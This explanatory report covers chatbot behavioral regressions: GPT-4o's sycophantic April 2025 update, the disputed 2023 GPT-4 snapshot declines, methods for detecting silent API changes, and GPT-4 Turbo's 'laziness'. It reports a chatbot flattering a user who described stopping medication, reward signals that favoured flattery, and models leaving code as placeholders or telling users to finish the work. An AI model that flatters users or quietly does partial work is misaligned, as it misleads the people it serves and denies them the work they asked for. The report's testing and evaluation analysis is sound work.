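# Behavioral regressions in chatbot updates: what changed, how each was noticed, and what testing would have caught it

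## What a behavioral regression is, and the GPT-4o case as a reference point

A behavioral regression is an unintended change for the worse in how a chatbot acts after an update. The chatbot may skip part of a task, refuse a harmless request, apply a rule where it does not belong, or take on an odd manner. The term comes from software engineering, where it means that a change has broken something that used to work. Programmers rerun a fixed set of tests after each change to catch such failures.

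Companies often update a chatbot without changing its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT. The April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company then explained in some detail how the update had got through its tests, which makes the episode a useful reference point for earlier and later cases.

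### Four conditions

A complaint about a chatbot concerns a regression only if the provider has changed the version people are using and the same kind of request now gets worse results. The results can be worse either by the developer's published standard or for what people already used the old version to do. It is also a regression only if nobody at the developer intended the results to get worse.

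A behavioral regression has to be defined over a kind of request, because almost any update flips some individual answers. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) tested five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 on classifying online comments as toxic or non-toxic. They used four wordings of the instruction and treated each pair of models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of wording and model pair, and 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. Even when overall accuracy rose, at least one previously right answer became wrong in 87.9% of cases. These flips are too common to treat each one as a bug. The paper concludes that a regression test should cover a group of similar inputs and fail only when the group's score drops past a threshold.

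A single average over everything would be too coarse, though. In the same experiment, one update gained 11.8 percentage points on general web comments and lost 16.8 on discussions among programmers, so whether it was a regression depends on which of the two a person needed. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a later study of models that judge search results, found a similar mixture in Meta's Llama models. Moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 brought a 6.7% regression with one standard prompt, but the upgrade was a gain on balance, since moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgments.

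Both studies could count right answers. For manners and judgment, somebody first has to write down a standard, and OpenAI has done so since 2024 in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says one reason for publishing it is to let readers tell whether a behavior is "a bug or a feature". The Spec is a limited standard for identifying regressions because OpenAI usually writes it up to three months ahead of what its models do, so a model can fall short of it without having got worse. It also covers only the model, not memory, monitoring or the rest of the product. Where no written rule applies, the test is whether people still get results as good as before on work they had already been doing with the chatbot.

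Whether a change was intended is the condition that outsiders are least able to check. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an example from January 2026. OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning before it answered at the Standard and Light settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The same change also lowered the Extended setting by mistake, and OpenAI restored that setting on February 4. Without the note, a user who found the answers shallower could not have known whether the change was deliberate, as it was at Standard, or a regression, as it was at Extended.

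A deliberate change can be very unpopular and still fall outside the definition. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, users protested, partly because they found its successor cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A fault present from launch also falls outside it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how Microsoft's Bing chatbot made threats and told a newspaper columnist that it loved him. This happened in 2023, when Microsoft first released the chatbot, so there was no better earlier version to compare it with. Finally, a user's impression can change while the system stays the same. People bring harder tasks, notice faults they had overlooked, or get an unlucky answer, since the same prompt can produce different answers.

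### The layers that set a chatbot's behavior

A chatbot is made of several parts, and the provider can change most of them separately. The base is the pretrained weights, the numbers that result from training a network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Most of the model's knowledge and ability comes from this stage. Providers seldom replace these weights because the training is expensive.

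Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more frequent. Several signals are used at once, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer. How much each signal counts shapes the model's behavior, sometimes in ways nobody was checking for. For example, eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* traces the chatbot's habit of mentioning these creatures to a rewarded style of metaphor.

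The next layer is the system prompt, the instructions that the provider places before each user's conversation. It is plain text, so staff can rewrite it in an afternoon. In January 2026 OpenAI changed it to give GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational default personality.

The product layer surrounds the model and consists of default settings, memory of earlier conversations, tools, and caching (storing completed work to avoid repeating it). The thinking-time settings of GPT-5.2 belong to this layer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline of the company's coding tool in early 2026 to three changes, two of which were also in this layer.

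Safety classifiers are separate programs that inspect requests or answers and can block or reroute them. In 2025 OpenAI used a router to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a different model.

The last level is the hardware that runs the model and the software that spreads requests across it. A fault at this level can make answers worse even when the model's weights haven't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded the answers of its chatbot Claude in August and early September 2025.

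Users see only the answer, so they cannot tell whether a careless reply comes from a cut in thinking time or from newly trained weights, or whether a refusal comes from the model or a classifier. The provider needs to know the cause to decide what to repair and what to test. Testing the model without its system prompt, for example, will not reveal a fault in that prompt.

### How OpenAI reviewed an update in 2025

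As of early May 2025, OpenAI's review began with a candidate model that combined many small adjustments to the training process, each of which engineers had first tried independently. The evaluation of that model had four main parts.

Offline evaluations test a model on fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI's covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. In the expert spot checks, or "vibe checks", experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well talked with the candidate model to catch problems that automated tests and user trials might miss. OpenAI concedes that these checks were partly a matter of taste.

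OpenAI's safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and the model's answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. For the most advanced models, OpenAI also tested for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and had people inside and outside the company attack the model to find weaknesses. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and their patterns of use.

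Of these four, OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as blocking, meaning that a bad result stops the launch. It was adding tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but had used them more to track overall progress than to block launches. People weighed the offline scores, spot checks and A/B results when deciding whether to launch. Flattery needs no malicious user, so the safety evaluations largely did not cover it.

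### The update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday, April 25. In the release notes, OpenAI mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds". The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them was an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT.

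OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the habit of telling people what they want to hear). As an invented example, suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If training adds the two scores and gives the thumbs signal a weight *w*, the frank answer gets 0.8 + 0.5*w* and the flattering one 0.7 + 0.9*w*. The flattering answer gets the higher total when *w* exceeds 0.25, even though it scores lower on the primary signal.

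The offline evaluations and the A/B test both looked good. According to four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users in the A/B test preferred this version and were more likely to come back to it daily. Some expert testers felt that the behavior was slightly off. The release process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because users had reacted well to it.

The wider public noticed almost immediately. On April 25, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in a post reproduced by PC Gamer that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattery. The same article reports a user's claim that, when told about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, the chatbot replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began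 restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

### Two accounts, and how far they settle the cause

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, appeared on April 29 and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It did not mention the added reward signal, the uneasy testers or the missing test. OpenAI disclosed those in a second account on May 2, where it also called the decision to launch "the wrong call". The second account thus adds a mistake in judgment to the training mistake described in the first. That admission is more useful to anyone designing a release process, because OpenAI already had some of the evidence against the update before the launch.

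Before either account appeared, an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, wrongly blamed the system prompt. The day after the stopgap change to that prompt, he wrote that the model had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The programmer Willison (2025) then published the old and new prompts side by side in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe", but OpenAI later confirmed that this phrase was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt since long before the update. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, stresses that the update had brought new weights.

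The behavior almost certainly changed for the worse, since OpenAI confirmed the change and reversed it. The cause is less certain. OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Its account includes no ablation, which here would mean retraining the same model without the thumbs signal and measuring the difference. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that several OpenAI teams examined the update and blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked. Their report agrees with OpenAI's account but probably draws on the same internal work.

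The two sources give different accounts of the warning. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy before the release. Both accounts could be true if the team's concern never entered the formal record. In either case, people who talked with the model noticed something that the scores did not show.

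The GPT-4o update meets the fourth condition, that the change was unintended, although OpenAI chose to release a version that some of its own testers had doubts about. Lambert attributes the change to a simple error in training and evaluation. He reports that a surprising number of well-respected people in AI thought instead that OpenAI had wanted it and retreated only because of the backlash. Their suspicion has some basis, because the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure inside the company by that April. But wanting people to return doesn't mean wanting the model to flatter them, and the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, uses the update as an example of a model breaking them.

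It is also unclear which update began the regression. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that Altman wrote on April 27 that the "last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI restored the update from late March, so that version was one of those he meant. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not go back further because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Comparing the April update only with the version before it would therefore have caught the jump in sycophancy in April but missed the earlier drift. To catch both, a tester also needs an older snapshot or a pass mark that stays the same across releases.

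One simple way to test for sycophancy is to give the old and new versions the same prompts, in which a user presents a poor plan or a mistaken belief, and count how often each version endorses it. Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, raised the harder question of what such tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. A company using such a test would also have to set a threshold for failure and be willing to hold back a popular model that fails.

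OpenAI promised on May 2 to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavior problems block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B results were good. Regressions still reached deployment. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. In March 2026 it released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible. A suite built on that principle in April 2025 would have tested for flattery, because the Spec already had a rule against it.

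## Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023? Telling a real change from an impression

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by that summer many regular users were convinced it had got worse. Some suspected the company was degrading it to save on computing, which OpenAI denied. Users' memories of better answers could not settle the question. But OpenAI's API, which lets developers call a model from their own programs, offered two dated snapshots, gpt-4-0314 from March and gpt-4-0613 from June, so anyone with access could test for changes by giving both the same prompts.

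### The March and June snapshots compared

Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran this comparison for GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). The first version of their study, from July, covered four tasks. In the mathematics task, they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told the model to think step by step. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, often improves answers by getting a model to write out intermediate steps first. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 821 characters to fewer than four because the June version skipped the steps and gave only its final answer.

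The coding questions were the 50 newest "easy" problems from LeetCode, a website that runs submitted programs against tests. LeetCode accepted 52% of the answers from GPT-4's March version and 10% of those from its June version. On 467 visual puzzles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each improved by about two percentage points.

The remaining task used 100 sensitive questions that a chatbot is not supposed to answer directly, such as a request to explain why women are inferior. The researchers labelled every reply by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% of the questions in March and 5% in June. When they wrapped the questions in a well-known jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training), the share fell from 78% to 31%. These are improvements by the study's standard, and OpenAI probably intended them. But the refusals became less informative, since the March version often explained its reasons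 in a paragraph and the June version wrote a one-line apology.

The prime-number result got most of the attention. Confino's article for Fortune (2023) had a headline about ChatGPT falling from 98% to 2% on "a simple math problem". Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* more carefully called the result a reversal in "apparent accuracy".

### Why the prime numbers misled

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that readers were treating the study's measure of behavior as a measure of capability. A model has a capability if some prompt can bring it out, while its behavior is what it does with the prompt it gets. Capabilities come from pretraining, and later fine-tuning (a part of post-training) can bring them out or suppress them. A model can therefore score low on one prompt and still have the capability.

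Narayanan and Kapoor then found that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. A program that calls every number prime would score 100%, and one that calls every number composite (divisible by a smaller number other than 1) would score zero, though neither can do any mathematics. To tell guessing from skill, they tried 500 composite numbers from the same range. Each was the product of two primes, and they left out any number with a factor below 30 so that shortcuts such as checking the last digit would not reveal the answer.

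The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these numbers prime as well, while the June version called almost everything composite. GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were guessing, that they were "equally awful", and that the update had changed GPT-4's default guess.

The March version's long answers looked like reasoning. In one, on whether 19997 is prime, GPT-4 listed the primes up to 139 that it would have to check, then wrote that none of them divided the number, without doing any division. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the line between carrying out a procedure and pretending to is blurred. They also confirmed that the June version did not follow the instruction to work step by step.

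Chen and colleagues revised their paper in October 2023, adding 500 composites of their own to the test. On the revised test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June score is about what a program would get by always answering "composite". The March score is too high to come from giving the same answer every time, which would score 50%. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right.

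The two experiments probably disagree because they used different composite numbers. The examples in Chen and colleagues' revised paper include 16450 and 9175, whose last digits show that they are not prime, and the March version handled numbers divisible by 2 or 5 correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor had deliberately excluded such numbers. The March version seemingly could find an easy factor when it wrote out its steps but could not test a hard number. So "equally awful" is fair only for the hard numbers. With this prompt, the June version no longer showed the March version's modest skill with easy ones, and neither experiment establishes whether another prompt would have restored it.

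The code result had a simpler problem. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which a chat window uses to display code in a box, and LeetCode cannot run a program that contains them. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that nobody had checked whether the code between the marks was correct. The revised paper reports that check. With the extra text removed, the March version stayed at 52% and the June version rose from 10% to 70% (from 5 to 35 of the 50 problems). With so few problems, part of the June version's lead over March could be luck, but there is no sign that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

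### What changed all the same

In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said there was no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability, but its behavior had changed and users needed slightly different prompts. They still thought the change could cause harm. People find out by trial and error which prompts work for them, and an update can undo that work. For example, a program that automatically runs GPT-4's code would work with the March version and fail with the June version, however good the June code was. The prompt had also specified only code, so the June version failed to follow an explicit instruction.

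The revised paper added several tasks, and the results for GPT-4 went in both directions.

| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes and 500 composites: correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| 500 questions on counting "happy" numbers: correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| 50 programming problems: accepted as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same 50 problems: accepted once other text was removed | 52% | 70% |
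| 1,506 opinion-survey questions: answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| US medical licensing exam: correct | 86.6% | about 82% |
| Program that looks up answers in Wikipedia: exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The happy-number task is better evidence than the prime task because the model had to count the happy numbers in a short interval, so it could not score well by defaulting to yes or no. A number is happy if you can reach 1 by repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. Chen and colleagues ran the task with and without asking the model to work step by step. Without that request, the two versions scored similarly, at 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. Adding it raised the March score by 56.6 percentage points and the June score by only 3.2. Most of the change was therefore in how GPT-4 responded to one common instruction.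 The June version usually skipped the working and answered that there was one happy number.

Some of the new tests were as strict about format as the original code test. In one, GPT-4 had to answer a question about the abstract of a scientific paper with "yes" or "no" in square brackets. Its score fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, largely because the June version wrote "[Yes]" instead of "[yes]". A person would hardly notice the capital letter, but a program that looks for the exact text would stop working.

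The update also fixed some problems. The program that searches Wikipedia could read GPT-4's answers only in a set format, which the March version often didn't follow. In one case, the March version correctly found that two politicians were both Democrats, but the program returned an error message because the answer was in the wrong format. The June version scored far better, so the same update that broke one developer's code tool would have helped a developer using this program.

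Whether the June update counts as a behavioral regression therefore depends on the kind of request. For step-by-step work and code-only answers, OpenAI had changed the version and the same prompts gave worse results. To count as a regression, the loss must also be unintended. It probably was, but this has not been confirmed, and the shorter answers could have been deliberate. The refusals of sensitive questions probably don't count as a regression, and GPT-4's new reluctance to give opinions may not either.

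OpenAI could have found the losses before release by running developers' existing prompts on both snapshots. The test would need to score the format of an answer separately from its content, or a misplaced formatting mark would be counted as bad code. It would also need questions whose correct answers differ, so that a model could not pass by giving the same answer every time.

### Blind votes on the two snapshots

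These tests cover narrow tasks with fixed answers, and most people use a chatbot for other things. Chatbot Arena, a website run by the research group LMSYS, collects broader evidence. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. In its December 2023 *Chatbot Arena* update, LMSYS rated GPT-4's snapshots separately for the first time, with 1201 for gpt-4-0314 and 1152 for gpt-4-0613.

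LMSYS had been using the Elo system from chess, which gives recent games more weight because players improve or decline. It was switching to the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes each competitor's strength is fixed and fits all the votes at once. That assumption didn't hold for GPT-4, which had changed in June, so LMSYS had to rate the versions separately, and this revealed the difference between them.

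On this scale, the expected share of votes for model A against model B is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R_A and R_B are their ratings and a tie counts as half a win for each. The older snapshot is rated 49 points higher, so its expected share in a direct contest is 1 / (1 + 10^(−49/400)), or about 57%. That is a noticeable preference, but a much smaller difference than a fall from 98% to 2%.

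LMSYS gave two reasons for caution. The Arena switched from the March snapshot to the newer one on June 27, so different people, with different requests and voting habits, judged them. The March snapshot also never faced the models that joined after June, which could make its rating unfair. LMSYS also listed the possibility that users actually preferred the March snapshot.

GPT-3.5 is a rough control because it went through a similar change of snapshots. Its June version scored slightly higher than its March version, 1112 against 1106. If the Arena's visitors had just become harder to please after June, GPT-3.5's June version should have scored lower too.

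LMSYS put gpt-4-0314 back on the site to collect new votes, and after the first 1,000 it was still winning at a similar rate. Far more votes had come in by late March 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took first place from GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024). A leaderboard in Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* gives gpt-4-0314 a rating of 1185 from 33,499 votes and gpt-4-0613 a rating of 1158 from 51,860. The gap had narrowed to 27 points, at which the older version would be expected to win about 54% of votes. Some of the original difference may therefore have come from the uneven comparison, but the older version kept a small lead.

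The votes measure what people like, which is not quite the same as ability. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) introduced rankings that control for answer length, headings, bold type and lists, because style was affecting the votes. The June version of GPT-4 gave much shorter answers in several of the tests above. If its everyday answers were also shorter, voters could have preferred the March version for its longer answers.

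### More use, more faults noticed

Peter Welinder, a vice president of product at OpenAI, explained the 2023 complaints differently. Digital Trends' *Here's why people are saying GPT-4 is getting 'lazy'* paraphrases him as saying that heavy users may think the answers are getting worse over time when the model is in fact becoming more efficient. Willison (2023) also thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were seeing more of the flaws.

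Even a careful user can get the impression that a chatbot has become worse when they are only using it more. Suppose a chatbot gives a bad answer to 2% of requests and never changes. Someone who sends it 10 requests a day will see a bad answer about every five days. If they come to rely on it and send 50 a day, they will see about one a day, which is five times as often, even though the failure rate is the same.

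If people are only noticing more flaws, saved prompts should still produce answers like the old ones, and judges who don't know which version wrote each answer should have no preference between the old version and the new one. Each person should also complain more the longer they have used the system. If the system has changed, its answers should shift around a particular date, for new and experienced users alike.

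Growing familiarity cannot fully explain GPT-4's apparent decline, because it could not have affected the happy-number scores, and Arena voters did not know which snapshot they were judging. But it may well account for some of the complaints. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in July that enthusiasts had been convinced of a decline "for the last couple of months", which puts the start around May. The API did not move to the June snapshot until June 27. A comparison of the two snapshots therefore cannot support the first complaints, though they could still be correct if OpenAI changed ChatGPT itself earlier.

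The best evidence would be a regular record of answers to the same questions, started before anyone complained. *ChatLog* (2023), an early example, put questions from 21 benchmarks to ChatGPT monthly and daily. Such a record can date a shift that a comparison of two snapshots would miss.

Such a record also needs a measure of how much the answers vary by chance. In Chen and colleagues' opinion survey, the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 27% of the questions. Running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June, so the difference between versions was well beyond chance. Without this check, a user who reruns one old prompt and gets a poorer answer can't tell whether the model changed. Users had the same problem that November, when many of them began to call GPT-4 lazy.

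### Detecting silent changes from outside

The 2023 comparisons were possible because OpenAI kept the old snapshot available. If a company replaces a model under the same name and withdraws the old one, outsiders can compare the new answers only with answers they had already recorded. Several research groups worked in 2025 and 2026 on making such monitoring cheap and sensitive.

One approach is to compare the style of ordinary answers. *You've Changed* (2025) compares two batches of text on features such as word count and the share of words longer than six letters. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This method could tell pairs of models apart, and a developer can run it on answers that an application already produces.

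Open-weight models raise a different problem. Anyone can download their weights, so many companies serve them, and a company might save money by serving a quantized copy, which stores the weights with less numerical precision. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method for checking a service against a trusted copy of the model it is supposed to run. The check is harder if the company sends only some requests to the quantized copy. Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model such as GPT-4, so they can't check it this way.

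*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of actual services. Before a model produces a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token it could produce, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour and asked for one token in reply. The log probabilities vary even when nothing has changed, because of other requests on the same hardware, so a single reading is weak evidence of a change. The researchers instead averaged each token's log probability over 24 readings, did the same for the next 24, and took the mean absolute difference across tokens. In laboratory trials, this measure could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

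They watched 189 endpoints (each one model as served by one company) for more than four months. They counted an endpoint as changed only if the difference was above 1.0, meaning probabilities typically shifted by a factor of about 2.7, and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the suspected changes, although users might expect a published model to stay the same.

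None of the 37 was on the 19 endpoints that OpenAI itself ran. That is some reassurance for developers who use its API, but it doesn't cover 2023 or the ChatGPT app.

No company confirmed any of the suspected changes. The researchers wrote to some of the companies. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, or a harmful change from a harmless one. At least one detection probably came from a superficial change in how the service turned tokens into text. The method also works only where the API returns log probabilities, as it did for 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a common gateway to many companies' models.

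Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that last restriction with a method that needs only the text of the reply. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. They then set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to zero, so that the model should always pick the most likely one. A small change in the weights makes no visible difference when one token is the clear favorite, but it can break a tie, so that a service that used to alternate between two words starts giving only one. The researchers prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero for a clear favorite and, for almost any change in the weights, grows without limit for a tie.

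Such prompts are easy to find. The team sent very short random prompts three times each, kept those that got more than one answer, and found at least one on 78% of 131 endpoints. In an earlier trial, the team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public change log confirms one of them. On January 29, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to an entirely different model with 14 billion. A developer who missed the notice would have been using another model under the old name. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint a year.

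Both Chauvin methods can detect that a model has changed, but tests like those of 2023 are still needed to find out what changed and whether it is worse. The methods also depend on controls missing from the ChatGPT app, where users can't set the temperature or read the log probabilities. For a complaint about the app, the available evidence is still saved prompts and whatever the provider discloses. Willison suggested in 2023 that the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here", because developers could not build dependable software on a model that changed without documentation.

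## Unfinished work: GPT-4's "laziness" in late 2023

In November 2023, people who used GPT-4 for long or repetitive work began to complain that it left part of the job to them. Programmers were especially annoyed to ask for a complete function and get only its opening line, followed by a comment such as "implement method here" in place of the code. aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) likens these comments to homework assignments. The Daily Dot reported that one user begged the model to write the code in full, without comments for him to fill in, and it did not.

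The chatbot answered other requests only in part or turned them down. Digital Trends reproduced a November 28 post by a user who had asked for a table and got only the first three lines. *Has ChatGPT really gotten 'lazy'?* (Matsakis, 2023) describes two requests by Matthew Wensing, a startup founder. When he asked for a list of upcoming calendar dates, GPT-4 first suggested that he try a different tool. When he asked for about 50 lines of code, it wrote a few examples and told him to use them as a template. Some users also disliked the tone. *ChatGPT users complain the AI is getting lazy and sassy* (Griffin, 2023) reports complaints that the chatbot told people they were perfectly able to do the work themselves.

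### What OpenAI said in December

On November 6, 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could take in much longer texts. Developers got it as the snapshot gpt-4-1106-preview. *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, on besthub.dev, dates the start of the complaints about short code to OpenAI's developer event that day. Some users had been unhappy since the dispute over the June snapshot, so not every complaint can be about Turbo.

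On December 8, OpenAI (2023) replied from ChatGPT's account on X, "We haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional," and added that it was looking into a fix. In a second post, which Search Engine Roundtable reproduces, the company said it did not mean that the model had somehow changed itself. It explained that differences in behavior can be subtle, that "only a subset of prompts may be degraded", and that customers and employees may take a long time to notice.

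OpenAI's first post ruled out only changes made after November 11, but it was easy to misread. One person replied by asking how a model could start behaving differently when nobody had changed anything, and Griffin also understood OpenAI to be saying that no change to the model explained the behavior. The November 11 update remains the obvious candidate, and complaints in late November are about what one would expect if it was the cause. OpenAI did not say what the update had changed.

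### Why complaints can rise after a model stops changing

Users discover a fault that affects few prompts only gradually, even if their use of the chatbot stays the same. If GPT-4 Turbo had done badly on 1% of requests from the day of its release, a user who sent it five requests a day would have had a 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%, chance of meeting the fault at least once on the first day. That chance would have risen to about 30% after a week and 78% after 30 days. The number of such users who had met the fault would therefore have grown about sixteenfold over the month.

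More people were also using the new model. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) reported that customers had moved over 70% of their GPT-4 API requests to GPT-4 Turbo by January 25. A developer who switched in December would not have encountered the November model's faults until then.

Publicity probably also increased the number of complaints. Once people were commonly calling GPT-4 "lazy", a user who got a half-finished answer had a name for the problem and a reason to post about it. A rise in complaints in December is therefore not evidence that the model changed that month, though the complaints themselves could still be accurate.

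### The proposed causes

OpenAI published no cause. Outsiders proposed several, and the evidence for most of them is thin.

One theory is that OpenAI had trained the model toward shorter answers. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon scientist Aditya Singhal describes how this can happen. The people who grade answers during training tend to prefer long ones, which look more thorough, so the model learns to write at length. Because long answers cost more to produce, developers add a reward for being concise, and if they weight it too heavily, the model starts leaving out work. Anthropic has since partly blamed a 2026 decline in its coding tool on an attempt to make Claude more concise. But Singhal was speaking generally, and nobody has shown that OpenAI rewarded brevity too heavily when training GPT-4 Turbo.

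OpenAI suggested that the change might not have come from any particular decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* summarizes posts in which the company wrote that separate training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in personality, writing style and how often they refuse. The company called the training of chat models an "artisanal, multi-person effort". If training runs vary this much, a model could come out less thorough than the last one by accident, and OpenAI would learn of it only by testing. The Decoder also mentions a hypothesis that OpenAI had distilled GPT-4 Turbo, training a cheaper model to imitate a larger one, and that some ability was lost in the process. That hypothesis was meant to explain why Turbo solved fewer coding problems, which is a different complaint from leaving them unfinished.

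A change to ChatGPT's system prompt may also have shortened answers in the app, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Programmers also got placeholders when they used GPT-4 Turbo through the API, where that prompt does not apply.

Many users suspected that OpenAI was limiting GPT-4's answers to save money or relieve overloaded servers. The company had a motive. Matsakis cites an estimate that ChatGPT cost nearly $700,000 a day to run even before GPT-4, and OpenAI had paused new subscriptions in mid-November because demand exceeded its capacity. But she found no evidence of a deliberate policy. If load had caused the shorter answers, they should have been longer at quiet hours, but scattered screenshots aren't enough to check this. She also reports that two OpenAI employees publicly attributed at least some of the problems to a known software bug, so the complaints may not all have had the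 same cause.

### The winter-break test

The best-known theory seems to have started half as a joke, when a user replying to OpenAI's post of December 8 wondered whether language models get seasonal depression. ChatGPT's system prompt includes the current date, and the model learned from text by people, many of whom slow down in December. A December date might therefore lead it to imitate someone doing less work.

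Rob Lynch, whom CIO Dive identifies as head of product at the legal-data company UniCourt, tested this through the API. According to his post, which Willison reproduced, he asked GPT-4 Turbo to write a machine-learning program without using ready-made libraries, under two system prompts, one giving the date as May and the other as December. He collected 477 answers for each month. The May answers averaged 4,298 characters and the December answers 4,086. A t-test put the probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference below 0.00000023.

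That makes a fluke unlikely, but the difference is only about 5%. Lynch's figures imply that the standard deviation of answer length was roughly 630 characters, about three times the gap between the two months' averages. If the lengths followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen December answer would still be longer than a randomly chosen May answer about 40% of the time.

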